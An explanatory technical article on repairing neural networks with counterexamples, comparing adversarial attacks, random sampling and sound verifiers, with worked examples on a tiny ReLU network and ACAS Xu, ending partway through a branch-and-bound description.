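# Adversarial attacks and sound verifiers as sources of counterexamples when retraining neural networks

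## Specifications, counterexamples and the retraining loop

Counterexample-guided repair is a method for fixing a trained neural network that breaks a written requirement. A program searches for an input on which the network fails, a training procedure changes the network's weights until it no longer fails on that input, and the program searches again. Engineers want such a method mainly where a single wrong output can do serious harm, as in aircraft collision avoidance, because a high average score on test data is little evidence of how the network behaves in the worst case.

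The loop dates back to at least 2010 and is still in use. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), for example, uses such loops as baselines for a new method. These loops repair and re-check each controller until a check first succeeds. The search for counterexamples can use an adversarial attack, random sampling or a verifier without changing the form of the loop. An adversarial attack follows the network's gradients towards a failure, random sampling tries inputs at random, and a verifier computes with whole sets of inputs at once and can prove that no failure exists.

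### A network and its requirement

Most networks in this field are ReLU networks. Each layer takes a vector z, computes Wz + b with a weight matrix W and a bias vector b, and then applies relu(t) = max(0, t) to every entry, though the last layer usually omits the relu. The weights and biases form the parameters θ, and net_θ(x) is the output for input x. A search for failures varies x with θ fixed, while training varies θ with the inputs fixed. For fixed θ, the output is piecewise linear in x, but it is not piecewise linear in θ because the weights of successive layers multiply each other. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) attributes the extra difficulty of questions about weights to these products.

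A very small network serves as the running example. It has one input, three hidden neurons and one output:

```
h(x) = relu(x - 0.699) - 2 relu(x - 0.7) + relu(x - 0.701)
f(x) = 0.5 - 600 h(x)
```

The function h is zero up to x = 0.699, rises linearly to 0.001 at x = 0.7, and falls linearly back to zero at x = 0.701, where it stays. So f equals 0.5 outside the interval from 0.699 to 0.701 and dips to -0.1 at x = 0.7. The requirement is that f(x) be at least 0 for every x from 0 to 1. The network violates it wherever 600 h(x) exceeds 0.5, which happens within about 0.000167 of 0.7, on an interval roughly 0.00033 wide.

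Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) formally define specifications and counterexamples in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*. A specification consists of a set X of allowed inputs and a set Y of allowed outputs. The network satisfies the specification when net_θ(x) lies in Y for every x in X. (A requirement may also be a list of such pairs, all of which the network must satisfy.) A satisfaction function, f_sat, maps an output to a number that is zero or more exactly when the output lies in Y. In the running example, this number is the output itself. A counterexample is an input x in X for which f_sat(net_θ(x)) is below zero.

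The satisfaction function also measures how bad a violation is. The input at which f_sat is lowest, here x = 0.7, is the most-violating counterexample, and deciding whether a network satisfies its specification amounts to finding that lowest value and checking its sign. Checking a candidate counterexample takes only one run of the network, but proving that the network satisfies its specification means showing that it does so at every point of X.

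A file in VNN-LIB, the usual format for specifications, describes counterexamples to the requirement, and the task is to determine whether one exists. "Satisfiable" therefore means that the network violates its requirement, and "unsatisfiable" means that the network meets it. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the second version of the format. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the field's yearly competition follows the same convention.

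### Robustness and ACAS Xu property 2

Two specifications recur throughout the literature on repair. The first is local robustness of an image classifier, which requires that small changes to an image not change its label. For an image x with correct class c and a radius ε, the allowed inputs are all images in which no pixel value differs from that of x by more than ε, and the output must score class c at least as high as any other class. A suitable satisfaction function is the smallest value of y_c - y_i over the other classes i, which is the margin between c and the highest-scoring other class. Boetius and colleagues use a radius of 0.03 on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, so X is a box in 784 dimensions, and each of their specifications combines 25 such boxes, each around a different training image.

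The second comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early design stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worry for certified avionics hardware, and developers explored neural networks as a replacement. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe the result: 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five values) and the time until vertical separation is lost (nine values). Each network has five inputs:

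- the distance to the other aircraft, the "intruder"
- the angle to it
- its heading relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed

The network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and outputs five scores, one each for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The selected advisory is the one with the lowest score, which is easy to forget when reading the properties.

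Property 2 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower. The distance is at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 kilometres), the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second, the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second, and the two angles can take any value. On all such inputs, "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score, which would make it the least advised action. With y_1 as its score, the satisfaction function is the largest of y_2 to y_5, minus y_1. Boetius and colleagues print the maximum over all five scores, but it has to exclude y_1, because the term y_1 - y_1 = 0 would make every output acceptable. The input set as written has no upper limit on distance or the aircraft's own speed, but its intersection with each network's bounded input domain is an ordinary box.

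Katz and colleagues checked property 2 on the 36 networks whose previous advisory was something other than "clear of conflict", and their verifier, Reluplex, reported violations in 35. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is distant, and Katz and colleagues later judged this behaviour acceptable. A specification can thus be stricter than its authors would want on reflection, and a repair loop enforces it regardless. Property 2 is best treated as a test problem for repair methods, not as a known danger in the aircraft system. It has lasted well in that role, and the 2026 competition still had an ACAS Xu benchmark.

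The number 35 is doubtful. Boetius and colleagues count 34 violating networks. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) attributes false counterexamples on two safe networks to a rounding bug in Reluplex. Subtracting those two from 35 gives 33, so the published counts still differ by one.

### The loop as an algorithm

The retraining loop needs a specification, a search procedure and an objective J(θ) that measures how well the network performs its ordinary task. J can be the training loss, or the distance between the new weights and the original ones.

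```
found = empty list
repeat
    choose θ to make J(θ) as low as possible, subject to
        f_sat(net_θ(x)) >= 0 for every x in found
    search X for an input x with f_sat(net_θ(x)) < 0
    if the search returns such an x, add it to found
until the search returns nothing
```

The list of counterexamples is empty in the first round, so the first step is ordinary training. In the version that Boetius and colleagues analyse, the search always returns the most-violating counterexample, and the loop stops when the minimum of f_sat is at least zero. With a weaker search, the stopping condition is the same, but meeting it is weaker evidence that no counterexamples remain.

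The training step can use many techniques. Some methods add the counterexamples to the training data with corrected outputs. In their experiments, Boetius and colleagues use a penalty method, which adds a penalty term for each remaining violation to the training loss. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020) depart further from retraining in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*. They split the input set into parts. For each failing part, they find the neuron whose output most influences the violation and adjust it until a verifier accepts the part or the budget runs out. The result is a set of networks with a switch that picks one according to the input.

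On the running example, suppose the first search returns x = 0.69985, where f is -0.01. Training can remove this counterexample by raising the output bias from 0.5 to 0.51. The network then gives exactly 0 at 0.69985 but still gives -0.09 at 0.7. Alternatively, training can change the three hidden biases by 0.01 each, which moves the whole dip to 0.71. The network then gives 0.5 at the old counterexample but violates the specification as badly as before, now around 0.71. Both changes meet every constraint that the training step enforces. The list keeps its old entries because, without them, the training step after the second change could move the dip back.

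### Infinitely many constraints, finitely many at a time

Boetius and colleagues express the gap between the goal and the training step as two optimisation problems. The goal is the repair problem:

```
minimise J(θ)  subject to  f_sat(net_θ(x)) >= 0  for all x in X
```

There is one constraint for each allowed input, and a box contains infinitely many inputs. Optimisation theorists know this form as a robust optimisation problem. After N counterexamples, the training step solves a much smaller one:

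```
minimise J(θ)  subject to  f_sat(net_θ(x_i)) >= 0  for i = 1, ..., N
```

This is a scenario problem, a relaxation that keeps only finitely many of the constraints. Any θ that satisfies all the constraints also satisfies the selected ones, but a θ that satisfies the selected ones may violate others, as the moving dip showed. Wurm expresses the same structure in logical form, requiring that some weights exist for which all allowed inputs give allowed outputs. The training step looks for such weights, but only the search can address the requirement that they work for all allowed inputs.

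The scenario problem relaxes the full problem by using fewer constraints, so its minimum objective value cannot exceed the full problem's. If its solution satisfies the constraint at every point of X, then it also solves the full problem, and no repair has a lower objective value. If training finds only a local minimum, the same argument applies among nearby weights. Confirming that the solution satisfies the constraint everywhere requires checking all of X.

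It is less clear whether the loop ever stops. Boetius and colleagues prove that it does for linear regression models under linear specifications and, with a mild assumption, for single ReLU neurons on a box. In those cases, a worst input always lies at a corner of the input set X. A set with flat sides has finitely many corners, and the loop ends when a corner recurs because its constraint is already in force. In a larger network, the worst input can lie anywhere inside the box and can move whenever the weights change. For these networks, they leave the question open when X is bounded and construct an example with unbounded X on which the loop can run forever.

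Whether the loop ends can also depend on which counterexamples the search returns. Take the model f(x) = θ - x on inputs from 0 to 1, again with the requirement that f(x) be at least 0, and let the cost be |θ|. The optimum is θ = 1. A search that returns the worst input finds x = 1, and one training step then sets θ to 1. A search that may return any counterexample could produce 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on. Each training step raises θ just enough to cover the latest point, so θ approaches 1/2 and the loop never ends. This example was constructed as a worst case, and Boetius and colleagues saw nothing like it in their experiments.

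*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) reduces infinitely many constraints to finitely many in another way. It replaces the repeated search with a fixed grid of inputs and requires a margin at each grid point, large enough to cover any change in the function between points. The margin is calculated from a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how steeply the function can change. The slope of the running example never exceeds 600, so on a grid with spacing 0.001, a value of at least 0.3 at every grid point would guarantee f(x) ≥ 0 in between. That grid needs about a thousand points, but a grid over the five inputs of ACAS Xu, with a thousand steps per input, would need about 10^15. The limit on steepness also has to hold for both the old and the repaired weights.

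### Floating-point numbers

So far the weights, inputs and outputs have been real numbers, but computers work with floating-point numbers, which have the form s × 2^e, where s has a fixed number of binary digits. PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two mainstream machine-learning libraries, use the 32-bit format by default, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). In that format, s has 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. The exact result of an addition or multiplication usually needs more digits, so the processor rounds after each operation.

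An example from *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows how much this can matter. The expression 2^24 + 1 - 2^24 equals 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because above 2^24 the format can hold only every second whole number, so 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24. The order also matters, since computing 2^24 - 2^24 + 1 from left to right gives 1 in either arithmetic. A neuron adds up many products, and different software or hardware may add them in different orders, so the same weights and input can produce slightly different outputs.

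In the running example, raising the output bias to 0.6 brings the bottom of the dip to exactly 0 in real arithmetic, which leaves no margin for error. In 32-bit arithmetic the constants 0.699 and 0.7 are slightly off, and the factor 600 magnifies the error, so the lowest output is about 0.000008. This output is still above zero, but with other constants it could just as well fall below. Boetius and colleagues guard against this in their method for linear regression by requiring f_sat to be at least 0.01 instead of 0.

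Rounding can also make it unclear whether an input is a counterexample, since the sign of f_sat near zero can depend on who runs the network and how. As a compromise in the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues required each submitted input to lie exactly within the allowed set, then ran the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output missed the violation condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input kept its points, but its answer did not count as evidence against a tool that had reported the specification as proved.

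The weights raise the same issue. Repair tools commonly search over continuous weights and round the result afterwards. Wurm argues that this changes the problem, because the known upper bounds put repair over a finite grid of weights and repair over real weights in different complexity classes. A tool should state which of the two it solves. Similarly, anyone writing a specification in VNN-LIB 2.0 must declare a number type for the network's inputs and outputs. Someone who chooses "real" allows the verifier to ignore rounding and, as Roy and colleagues put it, acknowledges that the answer may be wrong for the network as executed.

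## Attacks and sampling: what a search that finds nothing shows

Random sampling and adversarial attacks both test one input at a time, though an attack usually finds a violation in far fewer runs. Both are falsifiers, meaning they can find counterexamples but cannot show that none exist. A retraining loop that relies on a falsifier stops when it finds no counterexample, so the value of the repaired network depends on what an empty result shows about it.

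### Projected gradient descent

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that it is about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients. Boetius and colleagues use it for repair under the name BIM, short for "basic iterative method". Written for a satisfaction function, it tries to push f_sat below zero:

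```
repeat R times
    x = a random point of X
    repeat T times
        g = gradient of f_sat(net_θ(x)) with respect to x
        x = x - α sign(g)
        x = the point of X nearest to x
        if f_sat(net_θ(x)) < 0, return x
return nothing
```

The start is random because a gradient describes the network only near one point, and runs from different starts can end in different low points. To compute g, the software runs the network forwards and then backwards, as in training, but holds θ fixed and differentiates with respect to the input. The attack keeps only the signs of g and moves every coordinate by the step size α in the direction that lowers f_sat. Among all moves that change no coordinate by more than α, this one lowers the linear approximation of f_sat the most. If the step leaves the allowed set, the attack projects x back to the nearest allowed point. For a box, projection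 replaces any coordinate outside its range with the nearer endpoint. After T steps without a violation, the attack restarts from a new random point. Attacks on classifiers often raise the training loss for the correct label instead of lowering f_sat, but the steps are the same.

Users can check a counterexample without trusting the attack that found it. They confirm that x lies in X, run the network once and look at the sign of f_sat, which is conclusive unless the value is so close to zero that rounding could change its sign. A bug in the gradient code or a badly chosen step size can make the attack miss violations, but it cannot make a false counterexample pass this check. Charon, a verifier described in *Optimization + Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019), therefore runs PGD first and stops if PGD finds a violation.

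### An empty result on the running example

An empty result cannot be checked in a comparable way. PGD visits only finitely many of the infinitely many points the specification covers. The running example f dips below zero near x = 0.7, but outside the interval from 0.699 to 0.701 it has the same output and gradient as a network that outputs 0.5 everywhere. A PGD run that never enters the interval therefore follows the same path on both networks and returns nothing, although f violates the specification and the constant network satisfies it. Any finite list of test points can miss a violation in the same way, because a dip can always be narrower than the gaps between them.

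On f, a search is likely to find nothing. The gradient is zero outside the interval, so a run that starts there never moves. A uniformly random start lands inside with probability 0.002, so 100 restarts all miss with probability 0.998^100, or about 0.82. The probability of finding nothing is higher still if some starts inside the interval fail, which happens when the step size is too large. With α = 0.01, the first step jumps from the slope to the flat part, where the run gets stuck. With α = 0.0003, the run descends and then steps back and forth across 0.7, close enough to hit a violation.

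Random sampling has a smaller target than the attack, because a sample must land in the violating part of the dip, which is about 0.00033 wide. A thousand uniform samples miss it with probability about 0.72. But sampling takes less computation per point. If each of the 100 restarts runs for 40 steps, the attack computes 4,000 gradients and finds the dip with probability 0.18, while 4,000 random samples would find it with probability 0.74. Gradients are useful only where the slope leading to a violation covers much more of the input set than the violation itself.

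Splitting the input set also helps because, as Anderson and colleagues point out, the search is more likely to succeed in a smaller region. Cutting the range from 0 to 1 into a thousand equal pieces and starting one run in each puts two runs on the slopes of the dip. Projection onto the piece stops them from overshooting 0.7, so both find the violation. A thousand unrestricted random restarts would miss it with probability 0.14. But splitting works here only because the pieces are narrow enough, and with five inputs, pieces this fine would take too much computation, as the grid in the previous section would.

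Real networks may be easier to search than f. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They concluded that better maxima are hard to find with gradients, but acknowledged that there might be isolated maxima with much larger values, similar to the isolated dip in f.

### Flat and misleading gradients

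Gradients can also vanish on networks that are not flat. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace one such case to the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers. When a network assigns the correct class a probability very close to 1, every term in the gradient of this loss is close to zero, and floating-point arithmetic rounds it to exactly zero. They took a published image classifier on which almost every gradient entry vanished and divided its output scores by constants of up to 1,000. This left the classifier's decisions unchanged, because the same class still scored highest. PGD had been ineffective on the original classifier, but it gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness after the rescaling.

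They identify the fixed step size as a second cause. Their variant, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, restarting from the best point so far. They combined two versions of it with two existing attacks, one of which uses no gradients, into AutoAttack, a package that needs no tuning.

Some defences make gradients useless by design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, sort these "obfuscated" gradients by cause. Operations without a usable derivative shatter the gradient, random operations make it noisy, and very long chains of computation make it vanish or explode. They also list symptoms that should make an evaluator suspicious:

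- one-step attacks beat attacks with many steps
- attacks without access to gradients beat attacks with access
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs
- random sampling finds violations that the gradient attack misses
- a larger allowed change does not raise the success rate

The running example has the fourth symptom. Researchers came to treat the absence of all five symptoms as proof that gradients were sound, a practice that Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. The symptoms do not cover every case, so their absence is also inconclusive.

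The k-Winners-Take-All defence shows how badly gradients can mislead an attack. It replaces relu with a function that keeps the largest entries of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the input make the output jump. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, plotted the margin near clean images and found plateaus separated by jumps. The gradient on a plateau is accurate there but can't be used to predict the margin on the next one. They replaced the gradient with an estimate averaged over 20,000 random perturbations of the input, which smooths out the jumps. Under this attack, the adversarially trained version had an accuracy of 0.16%, compared with the 50.0% its developers had reported.

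Plain PGD can still be a strong attack. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, PGD with a fixed step size typically comes within 1% of the robust accuracy measured by an ensemble of attacks that needs much more computation. Auto-PGD often does no better there. But those tests used networks trained to resist attacks, and two attacks that agree closely may still miss the same counterexamples.

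### The guarantee that random sampling gives

Random sampling is usually the weaker search, but an empty result from it has an exact statistical meaning. Fix a network and a probability distribution over X, and let v be the violating fraction, the probability that an input drawn from the distribution is a counterexample. If v exceeds some level q, then N independent samples all miss with probability (1 - v)^N, which is below (1 - q)^N and therefore below e^(-qN). Setting e^(-qN) equal to a small number δ and solving for q gives the guarantee. After N samples without a violation,

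```
v <= ln(1/δ) / N    with confidence 1 - δ
```

For 99% confidence, δ is 0.01 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, so about 4,600 samples with no violations bound the violating fraction by 0.1%. The 99% describes the test, which a network with a violating fraction above 0.1% would pass at most one time in a hundred. It is not the probability that the network being tested is within the limit, which would depend on how likely that was before the test.

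The running example violates its specification at x = 0.7, where the network outputs -0.1, but its violating fraction under uniform sampling is only about 0.033%, a third of what the bound allows. A run of 4,600 samples misses the dip with probability 0.22. An engineer who finds no violations in that run can correctly report, with 99% confidence, that at most 0.1% of inputs violate the specification. About 13,800 samples would find this dip 99% of the time, but a dip a tenth as wide would need ten times as many.

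The formula does not depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs, so it is attractive for networks that no verifier can handle. But violating fractions shrink very fast as inputs are added. In the 784-dimensional boxes around images of handwritten digits, a violating region half as wide as the box in every coordinate fills only 2^-784 of it, or about 10^-236. A random sample of any feasible size would almost certainly miss such a region, though PGD might find it.

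The same formula applies to PGD's random starts, but here it bounds the share of starting points that lead this particular attack to a violation. If 100 independent restarts all fail, that share is at most 4.6% with 99% confidence.

### Fresh samples, repeated rounds and the choice of distribution

The derivation assumes that the network was fixed before anyone drew the samples. A loop that keeps testing on the same N inputs breaks this assumption, because it changes the weights until all N inputs pass. It would then report no violations, whatever the violating fraction. With a thousand fixed test inputs between 0 and 1, most neighbouring inputs are more than 0.00033 apart, so training can move the dip into a gap between them, and the network will pass the test. The guarantee holds only for a new sample drawn after the last change to the weights.

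Even with new samples in every round, each round gives a bad network another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the loop runs for up to ten rounds, tests each new network at 99% confidence and stops at the first clean result. If every network along the way has a violating fraction just above 0.1%, one of them passes with probability close to 10%. Dividing δ by the maximum number of rounds corrects this. For ten rounds, δ becomes 0.001, and each test needs about 6,900 samples instead of 4,600. If nobody knows the number of rounds in advance, round k can use δ/(k(k+1)), because these values add up to δ over all rounds. Round 10 then needs about 9,300 samples, only about twice as many as without the correction.

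The input distribution matters more. The 0.033% figure assumes inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the inputs in use are spread evenly between 0.69 and 0.71 instead, the same dip covers 1.7% of them. If a sensor reports x to one decimal place and all eleven values are equally common, x is 0.7 one time in eleven. A bound derived from uniform samples is false for such inputs, and an adversary who controls x can choose 0.7 every time.

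### Scenario optimisation

It might seem wasteful to draw thousands of samples, train on some of them and then discard them all for the final test. Scenario optimisation, a branch of optimisation theory, shows when samples that shaped a solution can also support a guarantee about it. The central theorem comes from Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*. Draw N constraints independently at random, find the cheapest solution that satisfies all of them, and let v be the probability that this solution violates another constraint drawn in the same way. If the problem is convex and has n decision variables, then

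```
P(v > q) <= sum over i = 0, ..., n-1 of C(N, i) q^i (1 - q)^(N-i)
```

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of N. The right-hand side is the probability of fewer than n successes in N independent trials that each succeed with probability q.

With a single variable, only the term (1 - q)^N remains, as in a test on fresh samples. The model f(x) = θ - x from the previous section shows why. Its specification requires f(x) to be at least 0 for every x from 0 to 1, and training minimizes |θ| while enforcing this only at N random inputs. Training therefore sets θ to the largest sample, and the inputs above θ violate the specification. These make up more than a fraction q of all inputs only if all N samples fell below 1 - q, which has probability (1 - q)^N. The guarantee is correct, but the trained model almost surely violates its specification because the largest sample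 is almost surely below 1.

More variables require more constraints. Campi and Garatti calculate that ten variables, a 1% limit on v and a failure probability of 0.00001 require 2,942 constraints. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (Calafiore, 2016) uses a simpler and more cautious formula, N ≥ (2/q)(ln(1/δ) + n - 1). An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 weights and biases, so by this formula a 0.1% limit at 99% confidence would take about 27 million samples, compared with 4,600 for a fresh test.

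The formula does not apply to networks, because their constraints are not convex in the weights. For the general non-convex case, Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*, summarise a theorem that replaces n with the "complexity" of the solution, the size of the smallest set of samples that would have produced the same solution. In general, the only limit on this number known in advance is N itself, so nobody can choose a sufficient sample size beforehand. Measuring it afterwards may require removing samples one at a time and re-solving the problem each time. The theorem also concerns the true optimum, which neural network training rarely finds. And it assumes random constraints, whereas a loop driven by PGD collects inputs that the attack has selected.

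For neural networks, a separate test sample is therefore easier to justify and much smaller. Calafiore builds such a test into a loop. Each round draws new design samples, solves the problem and checks the solution on new test samples, and the loop repeats if the solution fails on too many of them. If the test is ideal and each design step succeeds 60% of the time, the loop finds an acceptable solution within 23 rounds with probability above 1 - 10^-9. The test on new samples does not require convexity, although his analysis of the design step does.

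### Defences that later attacks broke

Researchers have repeatedly treated failed attacks as evidence that a defence against adversarial examples was robust, only for later attacks to break it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) surveys such cases, starting with ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, all of which Carlini and Wagner evaded. Athalye and colleagues then examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed without proof to be robust against attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partially broke the seventh, reducing its accuracy to 55%.

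By 2020, nearly all new defences came with tests against attacks adapted to them, up from about a third in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen of these defences and broke all of them, using only known techniques and attacks that were usually simpler than those in the original evaluations. In the same year, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and measured lower accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 classifiers, the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

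Tramèr and colleagues picked their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so these counts are not failure rates for defences in general. Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate the claims made for adversarial training, which trains a network on the output of PGD. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still describes adversarial training as empirically robust, but notes that it scales poorly and protects only against the kind of change used in training.

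Adversarial training is close to a retraining loop that uses PGD as its search, so its survival as a defence is encouraging for repair. But it depends on a strong attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that several defences, when combined with adversarial training, were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training no longer found adversarial examples reliably. A repair loop runs the same risk because it stops when the attack fails. Retraining can make the attack fail by removing a violation, or by surrounding it with a region where the attack's objective is flat, as in the running example.

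### Accuracy under attack and verified accuracy

A classifier's accuracy under attack is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and on which the attack fails. Its verified accuracy, which most papers call "certified", is the share for which a verifier proves that the classifier gives the correct label under every allowed change. The true robust accuracy lies between the two.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports both figures for pairs of networks with the same architecture, using AutoAttack for the first and the verifier α,β-CROWN for the second. The teacher network is trained with ordinary PGD adversarial training. The student network learns to match, on attacked images, the teacher's outputs on the unaltered originals. A second term in the student's loss penalises poor guaranteed bounds, which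 makes the student easier to verify. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet contain small colour photographs.

| Images and radius | Teacher under attack | Student under attack | Student verified | Student's gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.97% | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 |
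| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 |

Melis and colleagues report a verified accuracy of about zero for the teachers, because the verifier proved none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. With a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, if the images count as random draws. The gap is still clearly large for the teachers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and very small for some of the students.

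An image in the gap may have an adversarial change that the attack missed, or it may be robust but the verifier's bounds were too loose to prove it before time ran out. The size of the gap doesn't show how many images are of each kind. A gap of 0.02 points means there are few of either. The teachers' gap of 30 points or more shows neither that AutoAttack missed violations on a third of the images nor that those images are safe.

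Accuracy under attack and verified accuracy can rank two networks differently. In a direct comparison on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, CC-DIST, a rival training method, had higher accuracy under attack than the students' method (69.97% against 68.38%) but lower verified accuracy (59.80% against 65.20%). The true robust accuracy is between 59.80% and 69.97% for the CC-DIST network and between 65.20% and 68.38% for the students' network, so either could be more robust.

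The attack in such a comparison also has to target the whole system. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) studies a defence against patches stuck on signs, which classifies many masked copies of each image. With ordinary training, the defended classifiers were right on 72.8% and 74.6% of attacked images, but the defence could certify only 1.7% and 4.8%. Training on masked images raised accuracy under attack to 80.9% and 85.7%, and certified accuracy to 53.5% and 60.0%. The attack had optimised its patches against the undefended classifier, so the remaining gaps of 27 and 26 points may include images that the defended classifiers would get wrong if the patches were optimised against the defence.

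## Verifiers: what "verified", "violated" and "unknown" mean

Each allowed input that an attack tries gives an upper bound on the minimum of f_sat over all allowed inputs. A verifier also computes a lower bound, a number that f_sat provably never falls below for any allowed input. The result is "verified" if this lower bound is zero or more, and "violated" if some allowed input gives a negative f_sat. If the lower bound is negative but no tried input gives a negative value, the sign of the minimum is undetermined and the result is "unknown".

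### Two meanings of "sound"

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) calls a verifier sound if the specification holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It calls a verifier complete if it never answers "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. A third property, termination, means that the verifier finishes in finitely many steps. A verifier with all three properties always gives the right answer. A sound but incomplete verifier may fail to verify a network that satisfies the specification.

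Boetius and colleagues apply the words "sound" and "complete" to the search for counterexamples. Their searcher is sound if the values it computes are valid upper bounds on the minimum of f_sat, so every violation it reports is real. It is complete if it finds a counterexample whenever one exists. PGD is therefore sound and incomplete in their vocabulary, while Anderson and colleagues call such attacks "unsound" because a failed attack leaves the network's robustness uncertain. A searcher that is complete in Boetius's sense is never wrong when it reports no counterexample, so it is also sound in Liu's sense, which is the sense that matters for a certificate.

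"Violated" can also mislead. Many verifiers compute a set that contains all the network's outputs and some others. Liu and colleagues point out that such a tool may report a violation because the extra outputs break the requirement, even though the network satisfies it. Without an input that fails, this answer amounts to "unknown", and a retraining loop has nothing to train on. Ladner and colleagues explain that the yearly competition accepts a "violated" answer only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample.

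Not every tool in that competition aims at soundness, either. SobolBox samples inputs, refines the most extreme outputs with an optimiser and returns "verified" if the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound.

### Interval bounds

Suppose a retraining loop has repaired the running example by reducing the factor 600 to 400:

```
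r(x) = 0.5 - 400 relu(x - 0.699) + 800 relu(x - 0.7) - 400 relu(x - 0.701)
```

The lowest output is now 0.1, at x = 0.7, so r satisfies its specification with some margin. A verifier has to prove this without trying every x.

Bound propagation computes limits on each neuron over the whole input set, layer by layer. The simplest version keeps one interval per neuron. To get the lower end of a weighted sum, it uses the lower end of each incoming value with a positive weight and the upper end of each incoming value with a negative weight. It does the reverse for the upper end. Since ReLU never decreases, applying it to both ends gives the neuron's output interval.

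For x from 0 to 1, the first hidden neuron of r lies between 0 and 0.301, the second between 0 and 0.3, and the third between 0 and 0.299. The lower bound on the output is

```
0.5 - 400 × 0.301 + 800 × 0 - 400 × 0.299 = -239.5
```

This bound is valid but far below 0.1, so the answer is "unknown". The calculation combines the first neuron's value at x = 1 with the second neuron's value at x = 0.7 or below, and no single input produces both. Interval arithmetic doesn't track that all three neurons depend on the same x, but it takes little more computation than running the network twice.

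### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. Let z be the value entering a ReLU, with known limits l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU outputs z, and if u is at most 0, it outputs 0. Otherwise the neuron is unstable, meaning that it is on for some inputs and off for others, and the method encloses it between two straight lines:

```
α z  <=  relu(z)  <=  u (z - l) / (u - l)        for any α from 0 to 1
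```

To find a lower bound on the network's output, the method starts at the last layer, where the output is a weighted sum of neurons. It replaces each unstable neuron by its lower line if the weight is positive and by its upper line if the weight is negative. This gives a linear expression in the previous layer's neurons, and the method repeats the replacement layer by layer until only the inputs remain. Minimising a linear expression over a box is easy, because each input can be set to the lower end of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the upper end if it is negative.

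On r, all three neurons are unstable for x from 0 to 1. The upper lines of the first and third are 0.301x and 0.299x, which gives

```
r(x) >= 0.5 - 240 x + 800 α (x - 0.7)
```

With α = 0, the lowest value of the right-hand side is -239.5, no better than with intervals. With α = 0.3, the terms in x cancel and the bound is -167.5 everywhere, the best any α can give. This is still negative, so the answer is still "unknown". The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, and the α in its name refers to these slopes.

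### Branch and bound

Both kinds of bound improve when the input set shrinks, so a verifier can split a hard problem into easier ones:

```
pieces = list containing only X
while pieces is not empty
    remove a piece P from the list
    if the lower bound of f_sat on P is >= 0, continue
    if a tried input in P has f_sat < 0, return "violated" and the input
    split P in two and add both parts to the list
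return "verified"
```

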